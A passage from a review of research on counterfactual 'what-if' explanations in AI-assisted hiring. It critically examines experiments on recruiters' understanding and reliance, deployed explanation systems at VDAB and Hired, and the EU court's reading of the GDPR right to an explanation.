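| Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 (p = .33) | 2.59 → 2.32 (p = .11) | 2.68 → 2.20 (p = .004) |
| High | 1.98 → 3.35 (p < .001) | 2.29 → 2.55 (p = .18) | 2.48 → 2.04 (p = .007) |

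With what-if statements, the low group's average score fell from 2.93 to 2.36 correct answers out of five. For about 30 managers, that is about 17 fewer correct answers out of 150. If managers guessed the answers they didn't know, the drop corresponds to knowing about one answer instead of two. Scores in the medium and high groups did not change significantly.

Ranking criteria lowered scores in all three literacy groups. Important features made a significant difference only in the high-literacy group, where the average score rose by 1.37. Assuming each version had the same mix of literacy groups as the whole sample, scores rose by about 0.5 with important features, and fell by about 0.2 with what-if statements and about 0.5 with ranking criteria.

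Kalff and Simbeck suggest that counterfactuals are demanding because readers have to reason about a negated, hypothetical situation. But the ranking criteria, which contain nothing hypothetical, lowered scores at least as much overall. The counterfactual and ranking criteria columns both contain numerical conditions, such as a salary limit, while the important features column lists only feature names. Having to work with those conditions might therefore explain the lower scores equally well.

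### How firm the differences are

No group saw the plain version twice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding what-if statements from the effect of answering again. Managers may have been bored or tired when they judged the statements a second time, or they may have benefited from practice.

Comparisons among the explained versions avoid this problem because all of them were shown second. In the low group, scores fell with every explanation, by 0.57 with what-if statements and by 0.22 with important features. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that chance could easily produce this difference of 0.35 between groups of this size.

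The starting scores were uneven too. The low-literacy managers who later saw what-if statements averaged 2.93 on the plain display, the highest of the nine groups. An unusually high average is often partly luck, so the next measurement tends to be lower. The other two low-literacy groups started at about 2.7. If the what-if group had started there, its fall to 2.36 would have been only about 0.35.

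The opposite may have happened in the one group that improved significantly. Its average of 1.98 on the plain display was the lowest of the nine and not far above guessing, while the other high-literacy groups started at 2.29 and 2.48. Kalff and Simbeck call the result "astonishing" and consider both systematic bias and random variation as explanations. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the group's final score of 3.35 is the best in the table, well above the 2.55 and 2.04 that high-literacy managers reached with the other explanations.

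The table also contains nine significance tests. If no explanation had an effect, nine independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below .05 about 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). A common correction divides .05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of .0056. The p-values for the high group's improvement with important features and the medium group's decline with ranking criteria fall below this threshold, but the one for the low group's decline with what-if statements (p = .031) does not.

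Separate tests for each literacy group also can't establish that literacy changes the effect of an explanation. That requires comparing the groups' changes directly, and the paper doesn't report such a comparison. With what-if statements, the low group's significant fall of 0.57 and the medium group's non-significant fall of 0.27 may well reflect the same underlying effect. The larger gap between the low group's fall and the high group's rise of 0.26 is less likely to be chance.

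### Literacy or confidence?

On the plain display, the managers who rated their AI literacy highest did worst, averaging about 2.25 correct answers compared with about 2.8 in the low group. Kalff and Simbeck interpret this as overconfidence and recommend that future studies test people's knowledge of AI. However, the high group outscored the low group when the explanations showed important features or what-if statements.

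SNAIL measures what people think they can do. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduces a test with correct answers, lists it among the scales that measure only how people perceive their own knowledge. Such perceptions seem to be a poor guide to actual knowledge. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) combined three studies that measured both and found a correlation of .055, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. All three studies came from one research programme and used a different questionnaire from SNAIL, so the correlation may not be exactly the same for SNAIL.

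Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with other instruments in *How to Assess AI Literacy*. They gave 288 teachers in Taiwan a self-rating and a test that covered the same four areas: concepts, use, evaluation and ethics. The two scores correlated only weakly. Some groups of teachers overestimated their knowledge and others underestimated it.

The "low-literacy" managers are therefore better described as managers with little confidence in their knowledge of AI. Some of them may know more than managers in the "high-literacy" group. Kalff and Simbeck recommend AI training for HR staff. That may be sensible for other reasons, but this experiment can't show that knowing more about AI would help anyone read a what-if statement.

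Experience with AI can appear to increase or reduce the benefit of an explanation, depending on which experience and which benefit researchers measure. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether explanations written by a language model help people with charts that explain an AI's output. People who often used AI in everyday life gained somewhat more trust from the explanations, while those who often used tools for explaining AI gained less in perceived understanding.

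### What the statements asked

The paper includes two of the five factual statements, one of which is "The person in second place has more suitable skills." The skill-match column, which all four versions contain, is the obvious place to check this. On the CVViz dashboard, the applicant in first place had a lower skill match than those below, so the correct answer was probably yes.

If so, the important-features version contained a hint. It lists "qualification" and "skills" beside Tranh, who is in second place, while the what-if version mentions only salary and experience. A manager could have used the hint without understanding how the ranking worked. The important-features version may therefore have had an advantage partly because of the question chosen.

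The other printed statement is "The data foundation is known." None of the versions gives the source of the data, so a manager could reasonably answer either "no" or "you can't tell". If the answer key accepted only one of these, some careful readers lost a point.

Neither statement requires managers to apply a counterfactual or judge what causes what. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Standards for transparent AI in Human Resource Management (TRANKI)*, published the data with German and English labels for every item, so readers can check the wording of the other three. Those three probably don't require applying a counterfactual either, because the researchers compared scores out of five across all the versions, and only one version contained counterfactuals.

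Unless one of the remaining statements is very different from the two that were printed, the experiment shows that managers had trouble working out which conclusions a display supports. It provides no evidence that they mistook a claim about the model for a causal claim about the world, as Tešić and Hahn's participants may have done when they recommended an office plant.

The option "you can't tell" may have been the main difficulty. The people Xuan and colleagues interviewed generally understood what an explanation contained, but often not what it left out. A column about salaries and experience may make a dashboard seem better documented than it is, and so lead managers to answer "yes" to a statement about its data. The raw data, unlike the total scores, could show whether managers switched from "no" or "you can't tell" to "yes" after the column appeared.

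People who find a display hard to understand also don't necessarily make worse decisions with it. Cau and Spano (2025) ran a loan experiment with 288 people, reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable but decided more accurately with them.

### Questions that would separate the mistakes

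The experiment is part of HTW Berlin's project *Standards for Transparent AI (TranKI)*. According to the project, users don't need to follow a model in detail, but for many applications they need to understand what influenced a result so that they can accept or correct it. Testing this understanding requires questions that make people use the explanation, not just read a table.

The scoring formula for the three candidates lets us write such questions with known answers. Two of the questions below test whether a manager can apply the what-if statements to the model, and two test whether the manager reads the statements as causal claims. As in the experiment, the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "you can't tell from this display".

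| Question about the "What if?" version | Tests | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| If Muster asked for €51,000 and nothing else changed, would he still be first? | Applying the statement | No |
| Would a new applicant with seven years of experience rank above Muster? | Applying the statement | Can't tell |
| If Çelebi worked for five more years and then competed against the same two applications, would Çelebi come first? | Causal reading | Can't tell |
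| Does having five more years of experience make people better at this job? | Causal reading | Can't tell |

At €51,000, Muster would score 60 + 12 − 51 = 21, less than Tranh's 23. A new applicant with seven years of experience would score 26 and beat Muster when asking for €48,000, but would score only 19 when asking for €55,000. A manager who answers "yes" to that question is applying Çelebi's personal threshold to every applicant.

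After five more years, Çelebi would rank first only if the salary demand had hardly risen. The formula adds two points for each year of experience whether or not experience improves anyone's work, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean Çelebi would do the job better.

Many managers probably already believe that experience makes people better at their jobs, so researchers would have to ask a control group that sees only the plain version the same causal questions. They would also need more questions with definite answers, since a manager who always chose "can't tell" would get three of these four right. For example, they could ask whether Tranh would move up if she alone lowered her demand to €50,000. The correct answer is yes, as she would have 28 points.

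The answers should be counted separately for each kind of question. If a manager knows that Muster would lose first place at €51,000 but is sure that Çelebi will win in five years, they can read the display and have mistaken it for a forecast. A manager who gets Muster's case wrong needs a clearer display before anyone can find out what they believe about causes.

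## Experiments on decisions made with counterfactuals

How well a recruiter understands a what-if statement may not match how well they choose candidates, so several experiments measured the decisions people made with an explanation in front of them. Some participants chose between candidates, while others planned what a rejected applicant should do before reapplying.

### Hiring managers with a biased assistant

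In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), people recruited through Prolific played a hiring manager and made 60 choices, each between two candidates. Each candidate had an AI-generated photograph and scores from 2 to 10 for experience, education, references and soft skills. Only the photograph showed the candidate's gender.

Participants judged 20 pairs of candidates on their own, then 20 with recommendations from a supposed AI assistant, then another 20 on their own. The assistant favoured women in two of the four groups and men in the other two. One group of each kind also saw a counterfactual with every recommendation, for example that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been higher. The researchers excluded 69 of the 363 people who finished, mostly for contradicting themselves in the final questionnaire, which left 294.

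When the two candidates were equally qualified, participants followed the assistant about 70% of the time. The counterfactuals did not significantly change how often they followed it (p = .12) or how much they trusted it (p = .38). At the end, participants could write down anything they had noticed about the tool. Only eight described a systematic bias. Another 51 guessed at its rule, for example that it preferred education or the candidate on the left. More people may have noticed the bias without mentioning it, since the question was optional and about a third had nothing to report.

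### Explanations that were false of the system

The assistant used fixed rules instead of a model. In 14 of every 20 pairs, a man competed with a woman, and the assistant chose the favoured gender regardless of the scores. In the other six pairs, both candidates had the same gender, and the assistant chose the one with the higher total. To produce an explanation, the program picked a feature on which the rejected candidate had scored lower and generated a statement that a higher score would have changed the recommendation.

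In the mixed-gender pairs, the claim that a higher score would have changed the recommendation was false. If the assistant favours men, raising a woman's education score from 6 to 10 doesn't change its choice, but it would have recommended her if she had been a man. The claim could be true in same-gender pairs. A candidate with 24 points who loses to one with 27 would win if their education score rose from 5 to 9, but raising a single score could not close a gap of ten points.

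The experiment therefore mostly tested false statements in the form of counterfactuals. A search program that reran the rule would have rejected them as invalid. Kuhl and Bush chose this set-up because it gave them exact control over the recommendations.

True counterfactuals can also hide a bias. Kenji's would have hidden one if it had mentioned the extra year of experience but not his race. The results might extend to such cases, but no group in the experiment read only true counterfactuals, and no group had an unbiased assistant.

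Researchers can also design explanations to expose a bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole experiment in which explanations highlighted racial bias in an AI's recommendations. On most measures, people who saw these explanations made less biased decisions than people who decided without AI. The explanations did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it.

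### After the recommendations stopped

Kuhl and Bush also compared the choices people made on their own before and after the AI phase. They subtracted the earlier preference for men from the later one, so a positive result meant a shift towards men. To rule out differences in qualifications, they counted only pairs in which both candidates had the same total score, which left 130 participants.

People who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had read counterfactuals shifted away from it. The interaction between the direction of the bias and the presence of explanations was statistically significant (p = .003).

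The researchers had predicted a general shift towards the AI's preference but found none (p = .38). They had not predicted the reversal, and they report no separate tests of the shifts with and without explanations. A rough calculation from the published values suggests that only one of these shifts would be significant by itself. The evidence that the groups differed is therefore stronger than the evidence that counterfactuals reverse a bias.

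Each person's result probably rests on very few choices. The difference in total score within a pair had a standard deviation of about 5 points. If these differences followed a bell curve, about 8% of pairs would tie, or roughly one of the 14 mixed pairs in each phase. About 140 of the 294 participants would then get at least one tied pair both before and after the AI phase, which is close to the actual 130. Someone with one tied pair in each phase who first chose the man and later the woman would count as switching completely from men to women. Individual results are therefore very noisy, but this shouldn't favour any group, because the ties arose by chance. The 70% agreement figure also seems to cover only some of the participants, since the published test implies 206 rather than 294.

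Kuhl and Bush suggest that the counterfactuals caused reactance, an urge to resist what feels like pressure. They propose that the explanations made people vaguely aware of the assistant's preference, and that people overcompensated when they later chose alone. But the experiment did not measure reactance, and people who read counterfactuals did not trust the assistant significantly less or follow it significantly less often. Reactance could still have appeared only after people stopped using the assistant.

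The participants may instead have reacted to the assistant's bad reasons for its recommendations. Because the rule ignored the scores in mixed pairs, it must have recommended the candidate with the lower total in nearly half of them. A counterfactual that named one weakness of the stronger candidate would have drawn attention to the scores and made the recommendation look unfair. Participants could then have sympathized with the rejected candidates, most of whom were the same gender, without noticing the pattern. In either case, people who favour women because an assistant favoured men are still not judging candidates by their qualifications.

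### Wrong advice about job applicants

Neither choice is wrong when two candidates have the same total, so these results don't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on this question with 1,403 people. Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at an automotive company. They compared 16 two-page CVs with a list of criteria, which half of the applicants met. One group worked without help, and the others saw the result of a supposed prescreening, which was right for about 75% of the CVs.

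The table shows the share of correct decisions. The last two columns combine all the groups that received advice, with or without explanations.

| Participants | Explanation tested | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students | None | 68% | 73% | 58% |
| 242 HR employees | None | 68% | 71% | 56% |
| 328 students | Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 71% | 78% | 61% |
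| 143 students | Heatmap, no time limit | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| 320 students | Bar charts | 72% | 77% | 63% |

The first two experiments compared advice from an AI with advice from a colleague and found little difference. In the other three, some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's advice. Some explanations were heatmaps, which coloured the words in a CV according to how much they influenced the advice. Others were bar charts, which showed how fully the applicant met each criterion, in green for 100% and in red for anything less. If an applicant had only green bars but the AI's verdict was "unsuitable", the mistake should have been easy to spot.

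Neither heatmaps nor bar charts significantly helped people reject wrong advice. Compared with wrong advice without an explanation, the odds of a correct decision were 26% higher with heatmaps and a time limit, 25% lower with heatmaps and no limit, and 7% higher with bar charts. All three differences could easily be due to chance. The bar charts made people more confident when the advice was wrong. Cecil and colleagues think this may be because people had spotted the error, but decisions did not improve.

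Participants had some reason to rely on the advice, since always following it would have made them right about 75% of the time, slightly more often than any group was on average. They needed help recognizing wrong advice, which left their accuracy 9 to 12 percentage points below that of people who had no advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations in ordinary language. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

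Explanations can help when they make the AI's error visible. In a maze task in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the AI's proposed route sometimes crossed a wall. The more clearly the explanation showed this, the less people relied on the wrong answer. A counterfactual could expose a misread CV in the same way. If the counterfactual is that an applicant would be suitable with five years of experience, but the CV lists seven, the AI has evidently misread it. But the counterfactual doesn't expose the error if the AI has read the facts correctly and weighed them badly.

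Cecil and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, so their results can't rule out a benefit. Kuhl and Bush cite some evidence of one, a clinical study by Lee and Chew in which people relied on wrong AI output 21% less with counterfactuals than with feature importance scores.

### When the advice is a ranking

People may overlook an error in a ranking because they never examine the misranked applicant. In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024) gave 93 people a dashboard on which a supposed AI had ranked ten applicants. The participants, about 90% of them full-time students, selected the best five applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the researchers had placed two applicants too high and one too low. Participants had to open the applicants' detail pages to notice these errors.

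Participants paid most attention to the top of the list. In the first task, 36 of them looked most often at the applicant in first place. In 31 of the 186 selections, participants opened no detail pages, and all 31 contained errors. Participants who spread their attention evenly over the applicants tended to choose better.

Participants who had read a warning that the system could make mistakes opened more detail pages, but the warning did not significantly change the link between an even search and a good selection. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) also found that warning people about errors led them to check more, but telling them they were responsible for the decision did not. The two papers share five authors and nearly the same design, so they may not be independent evidence.

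Neither experiment included what-if statements. These might draw attention to applicants further down the list, as "first place with five more years" could do for Çelebi. They might also seem informative enough that a recruiter doesn't open the CV.

### Planning a new application

Rejected applicants deciding what to do next often face constraints that are not among the model's inputs. Barocas and colleagues had argued that such constraints could make counterfactuals poor advice. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested this claim in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*.

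Participants recruited through Prolific played a careers counsellor at a college. They saw the résumé of a student whom a company had turned down for an internship. The résumé rated each of four skills from zero to five stars. Participants also saw an explanation of the refusal, which they took to be feedback from the hiring manager. They could then choose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course would add one star to a skill.

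The plan had to get the student accepted as soon as possible. In the story, the student could barely afford rent and might have to drop out if evicted. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for a successful one-semester plan, 5 cents for two semesters and 1 cent for three, although no plan in the main tasks could succeed in fewer than two semesters.

The company's model added up the weighted skills and compared the total with a threshold. It had no information about the timetable or the rent. In half of the first experiment's tasks, the student could finish the courses in the counterfactual within two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, although a different combination would have worked in two. The researchers call the first kind of schedule aligned and the second misaligned.

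All three experiments used reason codes, a form of feature importance that lenders already use, as the comparison. These listed the three most important skills in order, without any amounts. Every participant worked with both kinds of explanation. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the explanation named on the left and the second is for reason codes.

| Explanation compared with reason codes | Plans accepted | Semesters, aligned schedule | Semesters, misaligned schedule | Share who preferred it |
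|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual (100 people) | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% / 26% |
| Bars showing each skill's weight (100 people) | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% / 24% |
| Two counterfactuals (102 people) | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% / 25% |

One counterfactual did not get significantly more students accepted (p = .57), contrary to what Upadhyay and colleagues had expected. With a misaligned schedule, it led to much later acceptance than reason codes did (p < .0001), a large effect by the usual convention (r = .61, with a threshold of .5). Successful plans took either two or three semesters. The average with one counterfactual was 2.90, so about nine in ten of these plans took three semesters, compared with only about half with reason codes.

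The participants' comments help explain the delay. When given a counterfactual, most participants simply chose the courses in it. With reason codes, many first looked for courses in the most important skill, found that none were available in the first semester, and moved on to the next skill. They also mentioned the student's deadline more often.

The bars gave more information than reason codes but led to slightly slower plans when the schedule was misaligned (p = .01). Some participants prioritized the top skill because its bar was long, even though its courses came late.

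Showing two counterfactuals raised acceptance by almost 16 percentage points (p < .0001), but shortened plans only when one of them happened to fit the timetable. In additional tasks where one counterfactual gave a two-semester route and the other a three-semester route, plans averaged 2.13 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.34 with reason codes. When both routes took three semesters, nearly everyone followed one of them, and some participants wrote that they had no choice. A third route would have been faster, but neither counterfactual included it.

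Çelebi could make the same mistake with the employer who invites everyone with at least 20 points. "Two more years of experience" would be enough to get an interview, but that is useless to someone who needs work by the summer. The list "experience, expected salary" would give no amounts, but it would at least show Çelebi that asking for less money might help.

### How far the course-planning results reach

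Upadhyay and colleagues designed the misaligned schedule so that the counterfactual would be slow and only one of seven successful routes would be fast. The result therefore shows how long the delay can be when advice and circumstances conflict, but not how often they conflict. They argue that one clear failure is enough to challenge the assumption that counterfactuals are always best, and that people face more unknown circumstances in real life than in the task.

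The task also suited reason codes in two respects. The program ordered the skills by their weight in the model, which shows exactly how much one more star would add. SHAP may instead put an already strong skill first, and an applicant given such a list might have planned less well. Participants had some room for error, because they could choose four courses when three extra stars could be enough. If features interacted, or if the limit on courses were tighter, the exact amounts in a counterfactual might be more useful.

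About three quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the alternative to reason codes. Those who chose counterfactuals liked the exact numbers and found them easier to follow. Those who preferred reason codes felt freer to make their own plan, and one described the codes as "more like advice". As in the experiments on predicting a model, participants' preferences were a poor predictor of what helped them.

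Upadhyay and colleagues recommend further work on showing several counterfactuals. Another option is to ask applicants about their circumstances before searching for a counterfactual. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites research in which letting people rule out actions reduced their frustration, while letting them set priorities made the task more demanding. A student who could exclude the third semester would get a route that fits their circumstances, if the program had the timetable.

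### Role-players, recruiters and applicants

Nearly all of these participants were imagining a job or a problem that wasn't theirs. This may matter little for junior recruiters. Cecil and colleagues repeated their first experiment with HR employees, who were 27 years old on average and had about three years of experience, and got almost the same results as with students. The strict list of criteria also left little room for the professional judgement recruiters normally use.

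In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs with or without advice from a simulated AI. They selected white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. Experience with hiring made no measurable difference.

Other comparisons suggest that online workers rely on AI more than professionals do. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and Prolific participants judged tutoring tasks with AI advice. When the AI gave a wrong label without any explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the Prolific participants 76%. The two groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave its reasoning in text.

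Professionals may also ignore counterfactuals. Upadhyay and colleagues cite interviews in which judges saw counterfactuals about the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The judges misinterpreted them at first and eventually relied on their own expertise. If recruiters responded in the same way, counterfactuals would influence them less than they influenced Kuhl and Bush's participants, for better or worse.

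Real recruiters don't necessarily adopt an AI's bias. Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed candidate lists on a working recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched by hand produced lists that were fairer in terms of gender than the AI's matches. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. The study did not examine explanations, and its recruiters could look beyond the AI's suggestions, unlike role-players choosing between two candidates.

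The gap between role-play and reality may be wider for applicants. A careers counsellor in an experiment can forget about a fictional student's rent in a way that a student facing eviction would not, so real applicants might be less willing to accept a slow route. They would still need to know that a faster one exists, and they cannot learn this from a single counterfactual.

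## Reports from recruitment practice and the law

Most participants in those experiments only pretended to hire people or apply for a job. Outside the laboratory, researchers have generated what-if statements from the data of real employment services and interviewed recruiters and candidates about the explanations they want. These studies can show whether a method is feasible and what people want, but not whether readers understand the statements.

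### Career advice from Belgian vacancies

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Employment Services*, Mazzine, Goethals and colleagues built a model that scores how well a CV fits a vacancy, using more than 12 million job listings and 3.5 million CVs from VDAB, the public employment service of Flanders, Belgium. They had no labels for good matches, so the score measures the overlap in skills, weighted by how popular each skill is. A search program then looked for the fewest changes that would turn "not suited" into "suited". For 1,000 randomly chosen CVs, explanations took about one second each to find and contained 2.48 changes on average.

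Mazzine and colleagues give the example of advising a business graduate to add Excel and Tableau, a charting program, to become suited for a business analyst job. In another example, a jobseeker would be suited if the CV did not mention carpentry and sewing. They suggest that this shows people what to leave off a CV, but following such advice would game the system without improving the jobseeker's qualifications. The examples illustrate possible uses and don't necessarily come from the VDAB data.

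*Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability* (Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira, Goethals and colleagues, 2023) predicted "job reach", the number of vacancies that a set of skills fully or partly satisfies. The data had about 1.4 million rows and 5,000 yes-or-no features, most of them specific competencies such as mastery of a software program. The researchers trained a model of many decision trees and counted a job reach above the 90th percentile as high. The search program, SEDC, tries changes and keeps building on the most promising combination until the prediction passes this threshold. It needed 3.33 changes on average and 56 seconds per explanation.

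SEDC never needed to change more than five features to flip a prediction. Changing the five features that SHAP rated most important flipped only 27% of the predictions, and changing the top five from LIME flipped only 7%.

They describe five uses for the statements: explaining job recommendations, increasing users' trust, complying with the law, advising jobseekers and planning training courses. To illustrate the last use, they identified the missing skills that appeared most often in the explanations for people with IT degrees. Adding the four most frequent ones gave 70.5% of the cases a high job reach, compared with 5.1% for the four skills that employers requested most.

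This comparison describes the model, not who finds work. "High" means the top tenth, so if thousands of people took the four courses and VDAB recalculated the percentile, only a tenth could still be above it. Those who took the courses would match more vacancies than before, but job reach doesn't count the other people who match the same vacancies. Mazzine Barbosa de Oliveira and colleagues warn that explanations are inferences from a model and not the root causes of real outcomes.

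Neither team measured whether jobseekers understood the statements, and neither reports that VDAB showed them to anyone. The earlier team infers that lay users will understand the statements because they are short, and leaves user tests to future work. The later team relies on previous research for its claim that counterfactuals are easy to understand.

### Feedback on profiles at Hired

Hired is an online marketplace where recruiters look for candidates. A neural network decides which candidates may join, based on profiles that include their skills, experience and expected salary. In *Providing Actionable Feedback in Hiring Marketplaces Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and two colleagues, who all worked at Hired, describe a method for telling candidates how to change their profiles to improve their chances.

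The method trains two networks against each other. A generator G proposes changes to a profile x, and a discriminator D estimates whether a profile is real or altered. Hired's own classifier C, which stays fixed, scores the result. The training uses the average over many profiles of

log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))) + log(1 − C(x + G(x))) + λ‖G(x)‖²

The discriminator learns to make this number large by telling real profiles from altered ones, while the generator learns to make it small by proposing realistic changes that raise the classifier's score and are not too big. Once trained, the generator produces its suggestion in a single step, without a new search for each candidate.

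The researchers used 3,029 profiles from San Francisco, each with 33 features. Candidates could change six of these, including expected salary and the number of words in the headline. On the test profiles, the generator took 1.6 milliseconds per suggestion, while the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues took 1.7 seconds. The generator's altered profiles also looked more like real ones. But they raised the classifier's score by only 0.08 on average, compared with 0.42 for the gradient search. With that gain, a candidate who starts at 0.40 would reach 0.48 and still miss the threshold of 0.5.

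The paper prints the suggestions for two real profiles, which both gained more than the average.

| Feature | First candidate | Suggested change | Second candidate | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected salary | $165,000 | +$15,000 | $180,000 | +$60,000 |
| Words in the headline | 4 | +5 | 4 | +8 |
| Verified years of experience | 10.83 | −4.71 | 18.83 | +1.09 |
| Classifier's score | 0.35 | 0.72 after all changes | 0.45 | 0.62 after all changes |

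Nemirovsky and colleagues call this feedback actionable, but they measure actionability only by the distance between the old profile and the new one. A candidate can hardly lose 4.71 verified years of experience. Asking for $60,000 more is easy, and the classifier may reward it because senior people tend to ask for more, but an employer may well react differently. The two suggestions also change other features, so a candidate who only rewrites the headline can't tell what effect that change alone would have.

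The evaluation was entirely computational. The researchers did not report showing the suggestions to candidates, asking how candidates interpreted them, or checking whether anyone who followed them got more interviews.

### What candidates, recruiters and companies asked for

In *A Co-design Study for Multi-stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023), Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev of Maastricht University interviewed two candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives for about an hour each, asking what they wanted from explanations of job recommendations. The recommendations came from a model trained on data from Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment website. Everyone saw three types of explanation, none of them counterfactual: a text written by ChatGPT, a bar chart of important features, and a graph of the connections between candidate and vacancy.

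The candidates preferred short texts with the salary, travel distance and minimum requirements at the top. They also wondered why the system had not recommended other vacancies that looked closer to the candidate in the graph. A what-if statement might help to answer this contrastive question, but nobody in the study saw one.

Recruiters also wanted text, partly to help them persuade candidates and companies. One said of longer explanations, "It's nice to have things to talk about." Both wanted to check the model's claims against the CV and the vacancy. The company representatives preferred a simplified graph and an easy way to look at alternative candidates, because the result "could be a close call". Margins between scores, like those for Muster and Tranh, would show how close the call was more directly than any of the three explanations they saw.

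Each group had only two people, so these preferences are only leads for further research. The researchers also touched on understanding by asking participants which features had mattered most. Some answered correctly but could not follow the explanation as a whole, so the researchers added a question to their interview guide asking people to put the explanation in their own words.

### Thirty people and a job recommender

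The follow-up study, *Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024), tested whether such explanations help people choose. Ten candidates, ten recruiters and ten company representatives each picked the best of five possible matches. Candidates chose a vacancy for a fictional jobseeker, and the others chose a candidate for a vacancy. The text, bar chart and graph explanations were all available, again without counterfactuals.

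Everyone did the task twice with the same five options. In one round, the explanations showed how much weight the model had given to each connection. In the other, the researchers had replaced these weights with random ones. The order of the rounds varied. A choice scored 0 to 3 points, depending on how far the two parties had progressed with each other in the Zhaopin data.

| Group | Correctness (0 to 3), random / real | Seconds, random / real | Trust (1 to 10), random / real |
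|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1.10 / 0.90 | 262 / 230 | 7.02 / 7.39 |
| Company representatives | 1.10 / 0.80 | 539 / 480 | 6.70 / 7.00 |
| Recruiters | 1.80 / 1.40 | 299 / 282 | 5.35 / 5.55 |
| Everyone | 1.33 / 1.03 | 366 / 330 | 6.36 / 6.65 |

With real explanations, people made slightly worse choices, decided slightly faster and trusted the system slightly more, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Only seven participants changed their choice between rounds, and they account for the whole difference in correctness. The statistical test also treated each person's two results as if they came from different people, which makes a small but consistent change harder to detect.

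The random explanations were not very different from the real ones. Both named the same facts about a candidate, and in the text a random weight might only change "very important" to "somewhat important". No group worked without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether having an explanation is better than having none.

Participants' comments during the task are more informative. Many picked facts out of the text and weighed them by their own standards. Recruiters and company representatives often chose a candidate whose work experience resembled the vacancy, and described this experience as the model's main argument. They did so even in the random version, where it had a below-average weight, which means they had read their own reasons into the explanation. A recruiter who already believes in experience could misread "five more years" in the same way, taking a statement about one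 applicant as proof that the model gives experience a high weight.

Schellingerhout and colleagues expected all three groups to want an explanation of why one option ranks above another, but found no evidence of this. Some participants already felt overwhelmed by the information on the screen. However, the five options appeared in random order, so there was no visible ranking to ask about. Participants did want explanations to refer directly to the CV and the vacancy, for example by saying that a job requires two years of experience and the candidate has them.

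*AI no matter what?* (Czernietzki, Westmattelmann and Foege, 2026) reports more recent interviews with 15 recruiters, who were ambivalent about using AI to select staff. Their attitudes depended on the context, and transparency was central to whether they trusted a system. This gives vendors a reason to add explanations to their dashboards, but recruiters can trust an explanation that they misunderstand. The Maastricht participants rated their trust in the system at 6.36 out of 10 when the weights in its explanations were random.

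### The right to an explanation in data protection law

In the European Union, applicants may have a legal right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

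An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. A court in Vienna asked what the agency had to disclose.

The Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and reached its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that people can understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it.

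The judgment then comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. It says the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible, for this kind of profiling, to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This lets a national court accept such an explanation but doesn't require companies to provide one. The court's press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly says such information "could in particular be appropriate". The VDAB researchers' claim that counterfactuals have the characteristics needed to comply with the GDPR is therefore plausible, but whether a counterfactual is sufficient depends on the case.

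The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. A decision that a recruiter makes after reading a ranking may fall outside this definition. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to an employer who always invites the top three candidates.

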